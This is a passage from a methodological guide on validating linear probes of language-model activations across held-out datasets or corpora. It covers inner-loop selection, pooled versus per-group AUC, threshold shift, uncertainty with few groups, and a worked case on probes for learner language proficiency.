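| Random validation data | a random part of every training group | no upward bias, but the choice may favour settings that exploit a confound |
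| Inner leave-one-group-out loop | each training group in turn | no upward bias, but the choice is unreliable with few groups |
| Selection on the test group | labelled examples from the held-out group | usually too high |

Random validation data are the easiest to set up, but using them assumes that the test group resembles the training groups. If one layer carries topic most clearly and another carries sentence structure, random validation will favour the topic layer wherever topic predicts the label. The held-out score is then valid, but it measures a badly chosen probe. Ferrer and colleagues give the example of a speech system tuned on speakers who are also in its training data. Tuning favours the version that has adapted most closely to those speakers, which is unlikely to be the best one for new speakers.

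An inner leave-one-group-out loop avoids this mismatch. With group *i* set aside, each remaining group serves once as the validation group while a probe trains on the rest. The researcher averages each setting's scores over the validation groups, picks the setting with the best average and retrains on all the groups except *i*. The researcher also has to recompute the scaling inside this loop. The method assumes that the training and test groups come from one wider population of groups.

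Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried all three methods on seven image datasets, with 20 random settings for each algorithm and test domain. For ordinary training, accuracy on held-out domains averaged 67.0% with random validation data, 63.8% with the inner loop and 68.9% with selection on the test domain.

The inner loop's poor result comes mostly from one dataset, Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is linked to the label differently in each environment. Accuracy there was 34.2% with the inner loop and 52.0% with random validation. On the other six datasets, the inner loop was only 0.8 points behind on average. *OoD-Bench* (2021) notes that Colored MNIST has just two training environments, so holding one out leaves much less data for training. The inner loop therefore makes more sense with nine corpora than with three.

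Choosing settings on the test domain can change which algorithm seems best. Invariant risk minimization looks for features that predict the label in the same way in every environment. On Colored MNIST, it reached 70.2% accuracy when settings were chosen on the test domain, against 58.5% for ordinary training. When they were chosen on random validation data, the two were about level, at 51.8% and 52.0%. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) stresses that it isn't realistic to assume the test environment is available for such choices.

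Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected settings on one part of the test domain and reported accuracy on another, so the advantage over random validation came from settings that suited the domain, not from luck with particular examples. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) treats this advantage as a measure of leaked information, which for ordinary training would be 1.9 points on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz see it as a sign that better ways of choosing settings might raise performance. They also warn that selection on the test domain can understate performance if the researcher allows only a few tries.

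Reserving one group only for choosing settings takes less compute, but the choice then depends on the peculiarities of that group. A researcher can also avoid selection by fixing every setting before looking at any results.

### The cost of an inner loop

Suppose there are nine corpora, eight candidate layers and three penalties. That makes 24 settings. Each of the nine outer folds has eight inner folds, so the inner loop needs

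9 × 8 × 24 = 1,728 fits

plus nine final ones, or 1,737 in all. One random validation split per outer fold would need only 9 × 24 + 9 = 225.

The researcher can halve the work of the inner loop. The probe trains on the same seven corpora whether corpus A is the test group and corpus B the validation group or the other way round, so one fit can serve both cases. There are 36 pairs of corpora, which leaves 864 distinct inner fits. The language model has to process each text only once, since the researcher can store the activations from all eight layers. At a minute per fit, the whole job would take about 15 hours on one processor, and the fits can run in parallel.

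*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) uses a shortcut that needs no extra fits. For each test fold, it picks the layer with the best average score on the other folds. This choice isn't fully independent of the test fold, because the probes that produced those scores had the test fold in their training data.

### Reporting the best layer

Some probe studies report the layer that scores best on the held-out groups. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) probed every fifth layer of several models for the language level of essays. They reported both the best layer's weighted kappa and the average over all layers. For a logistic probe on Qwen3-4B, the best layer scored 0.497 on held-out corpora, and the average was 0.381. Under a random split, the two figures were much closer, at 0.703 and 0.659.

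Reporting only the best layers would therefore reduce the apparent generalisation gap from 0.278 to 0.206. The gap for a sensibly chosen layer probably lies between these figures, because the 0.278 average includes layers that no researcher would pick.

*When Benchmarks Lie* also selects the layer and token position by held-out accuracy when it compares four models. For one of these, Llama-3.1-8B, it publishes the accuracy on each of 17 held-out datasets under seven combinations of layer and token position. These figures make it possible to compare different rules for choosing the combination:

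| Rule for choosing layer and token position | Mean accuracy over 17 datasets |
|---|---|
| the best combination for each held-out dataset | 85.8% |
| the single combination with the best mean over all 17 | 81.4% |
| for each dataset, the combination that did best on the other 16 | about 78% |

Only the last rule avoids using the held-out dataset's own score. It does worse than the second mainly because of LLMail, a collection of attacks hidden in emails. A probe on layer 27 at the end of the user's message detects 84% of these attacks. Without LLMail's score, the rule picks the final layer at the last token of the prompt, where a probe detects only 29%. The probes behind the other 16 scores were trained on LLMail. A full inner loop would exclude it from their training data and might choose differently.

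The effect of choosing settings on the test data varies widely. In *Character Information in Language Models*, the best layer's score exceeded that of the layer selected without the test data by only 0.001 to 0.019. The three folds were random sets of words, which probably differ far less than corpora do. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), choosing the layer on validation data instead lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the model's output only because it was chosen on the test data. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that picking configurations by test score was the most universal form of leakage across 2,047 datasets, and that its standardised effect was no smaller in large datasets than in small ones. However, the baseline was a configuration picked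 at random, so the effect includes some real benefit from choosing well.

A better report plots the held-out score at every layer, with a separate line for each group, and marks the layer that the inner loop chose. Readers can then see whether the result depends on a narrow peak. It also helps to state how often the inner loop chose each layer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that its inner loop chose layer 30 in 16 of 50 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8. Neighbouring layers were statistically indistinguishable, so this spread is a reason not to attach much meaning to layer 30 in particular.

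### Unequal groups and class weights

Groups often differ greatly in size. The learner corpora of Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan range from 209 to 1,352 essays, so a probe trained on them without weights will mostly fit the larger ones. To give each training group equal influence, a researcher can weight every example by 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples in its group. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) weights stories this way, so a long story with many examples counts no more than a short one.

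Giving every group equal influence in training makes each example in a tiny group count far more than one in a large group. In the malicious-prompt data, the smallest dataset has 400 prompts and the largest has 15,000, so weights of 1/*n* would make each prompt in the smallest count 37.5 times as much as one in the largest. Weights of 1/√*n* reduce that ratio to about six. Both lowered held-out accuracy in *When Benchmarks Lie*, by 1.0 and 0.5 points respectively. The training weights are separate from the scoring choice of whether large groups count for more in the final average.

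Class weights make the two labels count equally in training, usually by weighting each example by the inverse of its class's frequency. Each fold needs its own weights, computed from its training groups, because holding out a group changes the class balance. In the same data, malicious prompts make up 39% of the training prompts when the largest dataset is held out, but 52% when a collection of Enron emails is held out. Without class weights, this difference alone would move the probe's bias by about half a unit of log-odds between the two folds.

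### Datasets with only one label

Six of the 17 datasets in *When Benchmarks Lie* contain only malicious prompts, and five contain only benign ones. AUC is undefined on a held-out dataset with only one class, because there are no pairs of positive and negative examples to rank. Accuracy on an all-malicious dataset is the share of attacks detected, so a probe that flags everything scores 100%. An inner loop that validates only on such a dataset would therefore choose the setting that flags the most prompts.

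*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) deals with this by scoring its malicious datasets against a shared pool of benign prompts. For a clean test, the benign prompts must also come from sources absent from training. Otherwise the probe can rank the unfamiliar attacks higher just because it recognises the benign sources. One way to meet this condition is to hold out an all-malicious dataset and an all-benign one together. Six malicious and five benign datasets make 30 such pairs, and each pair gives an AUC on two sources that are new to the probe.

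## Scoring the held-out groups

After the last fold, every example has a prediction from a probe that saw nothing of its group during training. The generalisation gap compares these predictions with those from a random split. The fairest way to calculate it is to score each group separately under both kinds of split and average the differences:

gap = (1/*G*) Σ (*R*ᵢ − *H*ᵢ)

Here *G* is the number of groups, *R*ᵢ is the score on group *i* under the random split, and *H*ᵢ is the score on the same group when the probe trained only on the other groups. Both probes should train on about the same number of examples, as in the topic experiments of Waldis and colleagues, or part of the gap will come from the difference in training set size. Pooling the predictions from all the groups into one score for each kind of split can produce a large gap on its own, although it is quicker.

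### How pooling creates a gap

Suppose two corpora are the same size, one 90% positive and the other 10% positive, and a probe detects only which corpus a text comes from. Under a random split, the probe labels everything in the first corpus positive and everything in the second negative, so it is 90% accurate.

The probe's pooled AUC is also high. If we draw one positive and one negative example at random, there is a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 chance that the positive comes from the first corpus and the negative from the second, and the probe ranks these pairs correctly. There is a 0.18 chance that both come from the same corpus, and these pairs are ties, which count half. The pooled AUC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Within either corpus, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5.

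Now the researcher holds out each corpus in turn. Training on only the first corpus gives the probe no contrast between corpora, so it learns only a bias of ln 9 ≈ 2.20 and labels the whole second corpus positive. The reverse happens in the other fold. Accuracy falls to 10%, and the pooled AUC falls to 0.10 because the mostly negative corpus now has all the high scores.

The same thing happens to a probe that has learned something useful. Suppose a second probe also uses sentence structure, which agrees with the label 75% of the time in both corpora.

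| Score | Corpus only, random split | Corpus only, held out | Corpus and structure, random split | Corpus and structure, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Pooled AUC | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.945 | 0.145 |
| Mean AUC within each corpus | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The second probe ranks texts within a corpus equally well under both splits, yet its pooled AUC drops by 0.80. Both evaluations should therefore be scored group by group. Accuracy is misleading even then, because under the random split it is 90% in each corpus. The first probe also has no gap between its two scores, but only because it was useless under both splits, so the scores matter as much as the gap.

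Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pooled AUC into two parts:

pooled AUC = λ × (AUC within groups) + (1 − λ) × (AUC between groups)

where λ is the share of positive–negative pairs in which both examples come from the same group. For the corpus-only probe, λ is 0.18, the AUC within groups is 0.5 and the AUC between groups is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. The more the groups differ in their share of positives, the smaller λ becomes and the more the pooled score depends on telling groups apart.

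In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained an image network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health, so ranking patients by hospital alone gives a pooled AUC of 0.861. The network reached 0.931 on pooled test data and 0.815 at a third hospital system in Indiana, an apparent gap of 0.116. But its AUC within each of the two training hospitals was only 0.805 and 0.733. These average 0.769, so the network did no worse in Indiana than within the training hospitals. The Indiana score is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

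The pooled drop still suggests that the network was using differences between hospitals. When Zech and colleagues resampled the training data so that both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the internal and Indiana scores no longer differed significantly. But the drop doesn't mean that the network had become worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

Holding out groups doesn't remove the problem if the researcher then pools the results. Bulut studied probes that predict from the start of a model's reasoning whether it will solve a maths problem. Each problem is a group, and the attempts at it are the examples. A probe that read the activations after four tokens had a pooled AUC of 0.849, but its AUC was 0.496 within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures to compare. It detected which problems were hard, but not which attempts at a problem would succeed. A probe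 can detect difficulty in new problems too, so its pooled AUC could stay high on held-out problems. With only one attempt per problem, λ is zero and the pooled AUC contains no comparisons within a problem.

### Ranking collapse and threshold shift

A probe can fail on a new corpus in two ways that need different fixes. If the new corpus has unusual formatting that moves every activation by the same vector *δ*, every score changes by *w* · *δ*. The order of the texts and the AUC stay the same, but most of the texts may now fall on one side of the threshold. Moving the threshold by *w* · *δ* corrects this completely.

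No threshold helps if the positive texts stop scoring higher than the negative ones. The average scores of the two classes differ by *w* · *d*, where *d* is the average positive activation minus the average negative activation in the new corpus. This is zero when *d* is at right angles to *w*. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues call this failure ranking collapse, as opposed to threshold shift, in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026). Their probes for unsafe requests about images had AUCs of only 0.48 to 0.67 when moved to another benchmark. Resetting the threshold restored the intended rate of false alarms but not the ranking.

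Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) mainly encountered threshold shift in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*. They built a probe for rule violations in each of 20 regulatory domains and tested it on the other 19. The average AUC was 0.952 within a domain and 0.943 across domains, and no pair of domains scored below 0.79. A threshold set to give 5% false alarms in one domain gave a median of 7% in the others, but at least 26% in the worst twentieth of the pairs. Accuracy averaged 88% across domains but was close to chance in the worst cases. A larger shift caused ranking collapse. When the researchers withheld either all the compliance datasets or all the general safety datasets, the AUC on the withheld family was about 0.5.

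A few labelled examples from the new group may be enough to correct the threshold. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tests probes that predict whether a model has been given enough of a video to answer a question. In seven test settings, only 13% to 29% of the examples were positive, but the old threshold labelled almost everything "ready". Its accuracy was 23 points below the best possible threshold's, and resetting it on eight labelled videos closed 93% of this gap. However, even the best threshold was less than three points more accurate than always predicting "not ready". The probes' AUCs of 0.65 to 0.76 show that they contained information, but accuracy hardly reflected it because positives were so rare.

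If the researcher resets the threshold using examples from a held-out group, the resulting accuracy depends on both the probe and the new threshold. This result is valid if the researcher scores only examples that were not used to set the new threshold, and reports it separately from accuracy at the original threshold.

A drop in AUC within a group can't come from the choice of threshold. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to recognise correct answers to questions from one medical exam. The average AUC fell by only 0.03 on medical specialties absent from training, but by 0.12 and 0.21 on two other collections of exam questions. These drops mean that the probes ranked correct answers above wrong ones less reliably, which recalibration would not fix.

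### Why scores can fall below chance

Holding out a group with a higher than average share of positives also lowers the share in the remaining data, and vice versa. For example, say there are ten corpora of equal size, five of them 60% positive and five 40% positive. If the researcher holds out a 60% corpus, the training data are only 48.9% positive. A probe that has found nothing useful in the activations will then label everything negative and be 40% accurate on the held-out corpus. If the researcher holds out a 40% corpus, the training data are 51.1% positive, so the probe labels everything positive and is again 40% accurate. The AUC pooled across the held-out corpora is also 0.40, although it is 0.5 within each corpus.

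Leaving out one example at a time gives the most extreme case. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, the training data are 49.5% positive when the held-out example is positive and 50.5% positive when it is negative. A model that predicts the training average therefore gets every example wrong. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2025) reports that logistic regression on random data had an average pooled AUC of 0.23, where a fair test would give 0.5. The most strongly regularised models had an AUC of zero because their predictions stayed closest to the training average. A researcher who used this score to choose the regularisation strength would tend to set it too low.

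Austin and colleagues correct the bias by also dropping a training example with the opposite label, which keeps the class balance the same in every fold. This brought the average AUC on random data back to about 0.5 and raised the median AUC on 49 real datasets from 0.74 to 0.81. When whole groups are held out, the per-fold class weights described earlier serve the same purpose. The researchers advise against adjusting the predictions afterwards by the training average, since this made some models look better than they were.

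Small balanced datasets can cause the same problem under a random split. Suppose ten statements mention India and exactly five are true. If four of the true ones and three of the false ones go into the training set, a probe may learn to treat "India" as a sign of truth. It would then tend to misclassify the two false statements among the three left for testing. This lowers the random-split score and makes the generalisation gap look smaller than it is.

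Running the earlier label-shuffling check on the held-out evaluation reveals any such bias. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026) applies this check to classifiers of eye movements. With shuffled labels, the pooled AUC for separating native from non-native readers averaged 0.41 when the folds were unbalanced. With balanced folds and a separate AUC for each fold, the average was between 0.49 and 0.51. A held-out score of 0.45 would be slightly better than the shuffled-label average under the first method and slightly worse under the second.

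### Twenty-nine held-out datasets

Detecting malicious prompts raises many of these problems together. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained five kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B with 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets. Across five random folds, a linear probe's AUC was 0.998 and hardly varied. They then held out each dataset in turn.

| Probe | Mean AUC over datasets | Pooled AUC | Accuracy, weighted by dataset size |
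|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 0.796 | 77.5% |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 | 80.0% |
| Small neural network, average over all tokens | 0.844 | 0.747 | 79.8% |
| Attention, learned weighting of tokens | 0.918 | 0.810 | 81.0% |
| MultiMax, strongest tokens | 0.879 | 0.839 | 82.1% |

The AUC columns cover only the seven datasets with both labels. The other 22 have a single label, so accuracy is the hit rate on the nine all-malicious datasets and one minus the false-alarm rate on the 13 all-benign ones. Both rates depend on the threshold. David and colleagues kept it at a predicted probability of 0.5 because, if they had tuned it for each dataset, the results would have reflected that calibration as well as the probe.

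A hit rate means little without a false-alarm rate on similar material. The linear probe flagged every prompt in InjecAgent, a collection of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, but it also flagged 93% of xLAM, a collection of harmless requests that involve tools. The MultiMax probe flagged only 7% of InjecAgent and almost nothing in xLAM. For each kind of probe, accuracy on the two datasets averages about 53%. This average is only a rough guide because the probes that scored the two datasets had different training data, but it suggests that neither kind was much better than chance at separating harmful from harmless tool use at this threshold.

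The small neural network had a mean AUC of 0.844 but a pooled AUC of 0.747. David and colleagues infer that it ranked the prompts within each dataset roughly correctly, but that the scale of its scores changed from fold to fold. The attention probe has the highest mean AUC but the third-highest pooled AUC, so the choice of measure also affects which probe looks best.

The drop from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92 reflects a change in which prompts are compared, as well as any failure to generalise. The random folds mix all 29 datasets, so recognising the single-label ones can account for much of the 0.998, whereas the held-out averages compare prompts only within the seven datasets that contain both labels. Using the random-split AUC within each of those seven would give a fairer comparison. One of them, AgentDojo, is 99% malicious, so its AUC depends on roughly 50 benign prompts out of 5,000.

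Accuracy varied widely between held-out datasets, with a standard deviation of 25 to 30 percentage points for each kind of probe. For the linear probe, it ranged from 100% on InjecAgent to 0.4% on APIGen-MT, a set of harmless conversations involving tools. An average of about 80% is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on a new dataset.

### Uncertainty with few groups

The number of groups limits the precision of a held-out score far more than the number of examples does. If a researcher wants to know how a probe will do on a new corpus, each held-out corpus is one observation. With *G* groups whose scores have a standard deviation *s*, the standard error of the mean is

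*s* / √*G*

For nine groups and a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error is 0.15/√9 = 0.05. A 95% interval extends 2.31 standard errors either way, or about ±0.115. The multiplier is 2.31 because the standard deviation is estimated from only nine values. A mean AUC of 0.75 would be compatible with a true average from about 0.64 to 0.87.

Collecting more texts from the same corpora barely reduces the standard error of the mean score. Suppose each corpus's score has a standard error of 0.04 because the number of texts is limited. Unlimited texts would reduce the standard deviation between scores from 0.15 to √(0.15² − 0.04²) ≈ 0.145, and the standard error of the mean from 0.050 to 0.048. Halving the standard error of the mean would take 36 corpora.

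On the seven mixed datasets of David and colleagues, the linear probe has a mean AUC of 0.814. The standard deviation across datasets is 0.164, which gives an interval of ±0.15 around the mean. If the almost 45,000 prompts in these datasets were independent, the interval would be narrower than ±0.01.

Even these intervals are approximate. With nine groups, any two folds share seven of their eight training groups, so the scores aren't independent, and one unusual corpus can influence nearly all of them. The formula also treats the groups as a random sample of the corpora that matter, but researchers usually use whichever ones are available.

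Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, also has to keep groups intact. Mishra and colleagues resampled whole medical facts, keeping the correct and incorrect answers to each question together, because treating the answers as independent would have made the intervals too narrow. Their intervals describe the uncertainty for new facts from the same exam collection. To estimate the uncertainty for new collections, the researcher would have to resample whole collections. With only nine groups, even this simple bootstrap makes the interval too narrow. In the example above, it would give about ±0.09 instead of ±0.115.

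Comparing scores group by group can reduce the uncertainty. Some corpora are hard for every probe, and subtracting one probe's score from another's on the same corpus cancels this shared difficulty. The researcher should then calculate the standard error from these differences. The same applies to the generalisation gap, calculated for each group as the difference between its random-split and held-out scores.

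### Does one held-out test predict another?

A researcher with only one held-out corpus cannot estimate the spread and has to assume that this corpus resembles others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested this assumption on language models. The task was natural language inference, here deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned three families of models on one of two standard datasets and tested them on seven others.

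Good results on one dataset often didn't carry over to others. After training on the SNLI dataset, the 30-billion-parameter OPT model scored 86.0% on MNLI, which covers many genres of English. It scored 49.7% on PAWS, which uses deceptively similar sentences made by scrambling words, and where guessing would give 50%. A researcher who had tested only on MNLI would have thought the model generalised well.

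The researchers also tested whether scores on the held-out test sets improve together. Any two scores tend to rise as a model gets better at its training task. To control for this, they measured accuracy at many points during fine-tuning, predicted each held-out score from the score on the training dataset's own test data, and correlated the prediction errors. They found no consistent pattern. For models trained on MNLI, the correlation between PAWS and another test set, RTE, was 0.63 in a small OPT model and −0.99 in a small OLMo2 model. Correlations were generally higher in SmolLM, a newer model, but they didn't become reliably stronger with model size.

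Unlike probing, fine-tuning changes a model's own weights, so the exact correlations may not apply to probes. But the wide differences between datasets in *Latent Undertow* support the same conclusion, and Boglioni and colleagues recommend using several held-out test sets.

### What to report

- For every group, the random-split and held-out scores on the same metric, with the numbers of positive and negative examples. The within-group ceiling, the score of a probe trained and tested inside that group, is a useful third column.
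- The mean generalisation gap, the number of groups and an interval based on the spread between groups, since an average alone can hide a group on which the probe fails.
- AUC for groups with both labels. For single-label groups, the hit rate or false-alarm rate, with the threshold.
- Accuracy at the original threshold and, separately, after any recalibration, with the number of labelled examples used.
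- The score that the same procedure gives with shuffled labels.
- Pooled scores only alongside the separate group scores.

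## A worked case: language proficiency across nine learner corpora

Beginners and advanced learners usually write about different things in language exams, so these exams closely resemble the invented essay corpus of the first worked example. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan tested whether probes for language proficiency still work on corpora left out of training. They gathered 6,049 texts by learners of seven languages from nine corpora, and trained the probes on embedding models. The probes did well under a random split, but on held-out corpora they lost most of their advantage over simple measures of text length.

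The labels are levels of the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), a scale that schools and exam boards use for many languages. A1 and A2 describe basic users, B1 and B2 independent users, and C1 and C2 proficient users. Nearly all the C2 texts came from two of the corpora, so the researchers merged C1 and C2 into one level, C+. In the average levels below, A1 is 1 and C+ is 5.

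| Corpus | Language | Texts | Average level | Source of the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZAEBUC | Arabic | 209 | 3.5 | average of three raters |
| MERLIN-cs | Czech | 439 | 2.8 | trained raters with a common grid |
| CEFR-ASAG | English | 299 | 3.2 | average of three raters |
| ICLE500 | English | 488 | 4.1 | comparisons of pairs of essays by 37 online judges |
| ELLE | Estonian | 1,352 | 3.4 | not documented |
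| MERLIN-de | German | 1,033 | 3.0 | trained raters with a common grid |
| MERLIN-it | Italian | 806 | 2.5 | trained raters with a common grid |
| COPLE2 | Portuguese | 942 | 2.7 | language-school tests and accreditation exams |
| PEAPL2 | Portuguese | 481 | 2.8 | level of the course the student attended |

The researchers used three sizes of one embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They took activations from every fifth layer and trained five kinds of probe on them:

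- linear regression, which predicts the level as a number
- ordinal regression, which also uses a single direction but learns where the boundaries between levels fall, so the step from B1 to B2 can be longer than the step from A1 to A2
- logistic regression, which learns a separate direction for each level
- a small neural network that predicts a number
- a small neural network that predicts a level.

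The baseline predicted the level from total text length, average sentence length and average word length, without a language model. It used XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. For the random split, the researchers set aside 20% of all the texts, keeping the mix of levels the same. They also held out each corpus in turn. The random-split probes trained on about 4,840 texts and the held-out probes on 4,697 to 5,840, so a lack of training data doesn't explain the lower scores on held-out corpora.

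### How exams tie topic to level

The three MERLIN corpora show how topic becomes a confound. Boyd, Hana and colleagues (2014) explain in *The MERLIN corpus* that the texts come from standardised exams, with at least two writing tasks for each exam level in each language. In many tasks, candidates write a letter to a friend or a business. In one German task at B2, they read a job advertisement and write a formal application. A German text about someone's job qualifications therefore probably comes from a B2 exam, regardless of its grammar.

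Trained raters then graded every text independently of the exam level, which makes the link between topic and label less direct. The Italian part contains about 200 texts from the exam at each level from A1 to B2, but only two of its texts were rated B2. A probe trained on these texts would score well if it recognised the B2 exam tasks and predicted B1 or lower for them. That rule would fail on a corpus in which most candidates for a B2 exam wrote at B2.

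Topic can also identify a whole corpus. Every writer in ICLE500 answered the same prompt, so topic can't separate strong essays from weak ones within that corpus. But ICLE500 has the highest average level of the nine corpora, so under a random split, a probe can learn to identify its essays by topic and raise its predictions for them by about a level. The probe can't learn this shortcut when the researchers hold ICLE500 out of training.

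### Quadratic weighted kappa

The study scores its probes by quadratic weighted kappa, the usual measure for automatic essay scoring. It treats levels as equally spaced numbers and penalises each error by its square, so predicting B2 for an A2 text costs four times as much as predicting B1. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, reduce the standard definition to a ratio of squared differences:

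κ = 1 − observed/expected

Here, "observed" is the mean squared difference between each text's label and its own prediction. "Expected" is the mean squared difference when every label is paired with every prediction, which is what chance would give. Agreement worse than chance makes kappa negative. Four essays are enough to show how it behaves:

| True levels | Predicted levels | Observed | Expected | κ |
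|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 4.5 | 2.5 | −0.80 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.71 |
| 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 2, 2, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.33 |

The first two rows both have two wrong predictions, but the errors in the second are three times as large. The fourth row has the same number and size of errors as the first, yet kappa falls from 0.80 to zero because the essays cover only two levels. In the third and fifth rows, the predictions rank the essays perfectly but are one level too high, which lowers kappa more when the true levels are close together.

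These effects follow from a formula in Uto (2026), *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*:

κ ≈ *r* × 2*σ*₁*σ*₂ / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)²)

where *r* is the correlation between labels and predictions, *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are their standard deviations, and *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are their means. The fraction equals 1 only if the predictions have the same mean and spread as the labels. A low kappa on a new corpus can therefore come from poor ranking or from predictions on the wrong scale, much as accuracy can fall because of ranking collapse or threshold shift.

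### The results

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan report these averages over all models, probe types and layers:

| | Random split | Held-out corpora | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 0.643 | 0.369 | 0.274 |
| Surface baseline | 0.446 | 0.336 | 0.110 |
| Probes' lead over the baseline | 0.197 | 0.033 | 0.164 |

On held-out corpora, the probes' scores fell by about 43% and the baseline's by about 25%, so the probes' lead over the baseline shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

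These averages include many poor layers. Across the three models, the average score at each probe's best layer was 0.70 under the random split and 0.44 on held-out corpora. The probes' lead over the baseline fell from 0.25 to 0.11, a large loss, but they were still clearly ahead. The highest held-out score was 0.512, from the neural network probe that predicts a number, on Qwen3-8B. Choosing layers by their held-out scores inflates these figures somewhat, but even the lowest best-layer score, 0.377, beat the baseline.

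Scores on the random split poorly predicted which probe would do best on held-out corpora. On Qwen3-0.6B, the neural network that predicts a level had the highest best-layer score of the five probes under the random split (0.704) and the lowest on held-out corpora (0.391). Linear regression did best on held-out corpora, with 0.451, but it did worst on Qwen3-8B, where its average over all layers was 0.248, below the baseline's 0.336.

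Results were also less stable across layers on held-out corpora. The best model and the best type of probe changed from one tested layer to the next, whereas scores under the random split reliably peaked in the middle layers. Probes did much worse on CEFR-ASAG in the earliest layers than in later ones. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest that early layers mostly represent themes, so a probe there may have learned to associate family life, for example, with low proficiency. This explanation would fit CEFR-ASAG, where everyone answered the same prompt according to the paper, but the researchers didn't test it.

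### The residuals

The researchers examined how two probes on Qwen3-4B failed by looking at their residuals, the differences between true and predicted levels. Under the random split, linear regression sometimes predicted values below A1 or above C+, but it still recognised intermediate texts. On held-out corpora, its predictions fell outside this range far more often. From about layer 27, its errors became very large, and when the researchers rescaled each layer's predictions to run from A1 to C+, they were spread almost evenly over the levels. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the probes had learned peculiarities of the training corpora instead of proficiency.

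The residuals show that the linear regression failed badly, but other causes could produce the same pattern. Linear regression on Qwen3-8B has 4,097 parameters, and the random split has only about 4,840 training texts. With only a light penalty on the weights, such a regression can fit chance patterns in its training data and make very inaccurate predictions on new texts. Ordinal regression also uses a single direction, yet it averaged 0.647 over the layers of Qwen3-8B under the random split, compared with 0.531 for linear regression. This suggests that some of the linear regression's poor performance comes from how it was fitted.

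The researchers also suggest that Qwen3-4B changes from a linear to a non-linear representation of proficiency around layer 25. If so, ordinal regression should get worse there too. For that model, ordinal regression averaged 0.365 on held-out corpora, against 0.323 for linear regression and 0.395 for the neural network that predicts a number. Comparing the three at each late layer would test the idea better than these averages do.

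Predictions that are too spread out also lower kappa, even when they rank texts well. If their standard deviation is three times that of the labels, the fraction in Uto's formula is 6/10, so a correlation of 0.7 gives a kappa of 0.42. Reporting a rank correlation would help separate the two problems. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), a study of argumentative essays, reports Kendall's τ because kappa is sensitive to the distribution of scores.

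### Estonian and Arabic

The Estonian and Arabic corpora, the only two in non-Indo-European languages, had the lowest held-out scores in the final layer of Qwen3-4B. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest that embedding models may represent proficiency differently in such languages, which could put people learning them at a disadvantage.

The narrow range of levels may also explain the Arabic result. In ZAEBUC, 191 of the 209 texts are at B1 or B2, so even small errors lower kappa considerably. This doesn't explain the Estonian result, because ELLE has plenty of texts at every level from A2 to C+. But nobody has documented how ELLE's levels were assigned, so its labels may follow a different standard. With only one corpus per language, the study can't show whether the problem is Estonian or ELLE itself. Probes usually work better in the middle layers, so it would also be worth checking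 whether results on the two corpora are as poor there.

### How much of the drop comes from kappa

The nine corpora differ so much in their range of levels that equally accurate predictions can produce very different kappas. Suppose a probe gets two thirds of the texts in every corpus right and misses the rest by one level, and its predictions have the same mean and spread as the true levels. Its kappa would be 0.92 on COPLE2, which covers all five levels fairly evenly, but 0.49 on MERLIN-it, where 775 of the 806 texts are at A2 or B1.

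Pooling all the texts gives this imaginary probe a kappa of 0.86, while averaging the kappas of the nine corpora gives 0.76. Comparing a pooled random-split score with an average over held-out corpora would therefore show a gap of 0.10 even though the probe did equally well in both tests. The paper doesn't say whether its random-split kappa is pooled. If it is, the probes can also raise their score by recognising which corpus a text comes from. Predicting each corpus's average level for all its texts would give a pooled kappa of about 0.28, although the kappa within every corpus would be zero.

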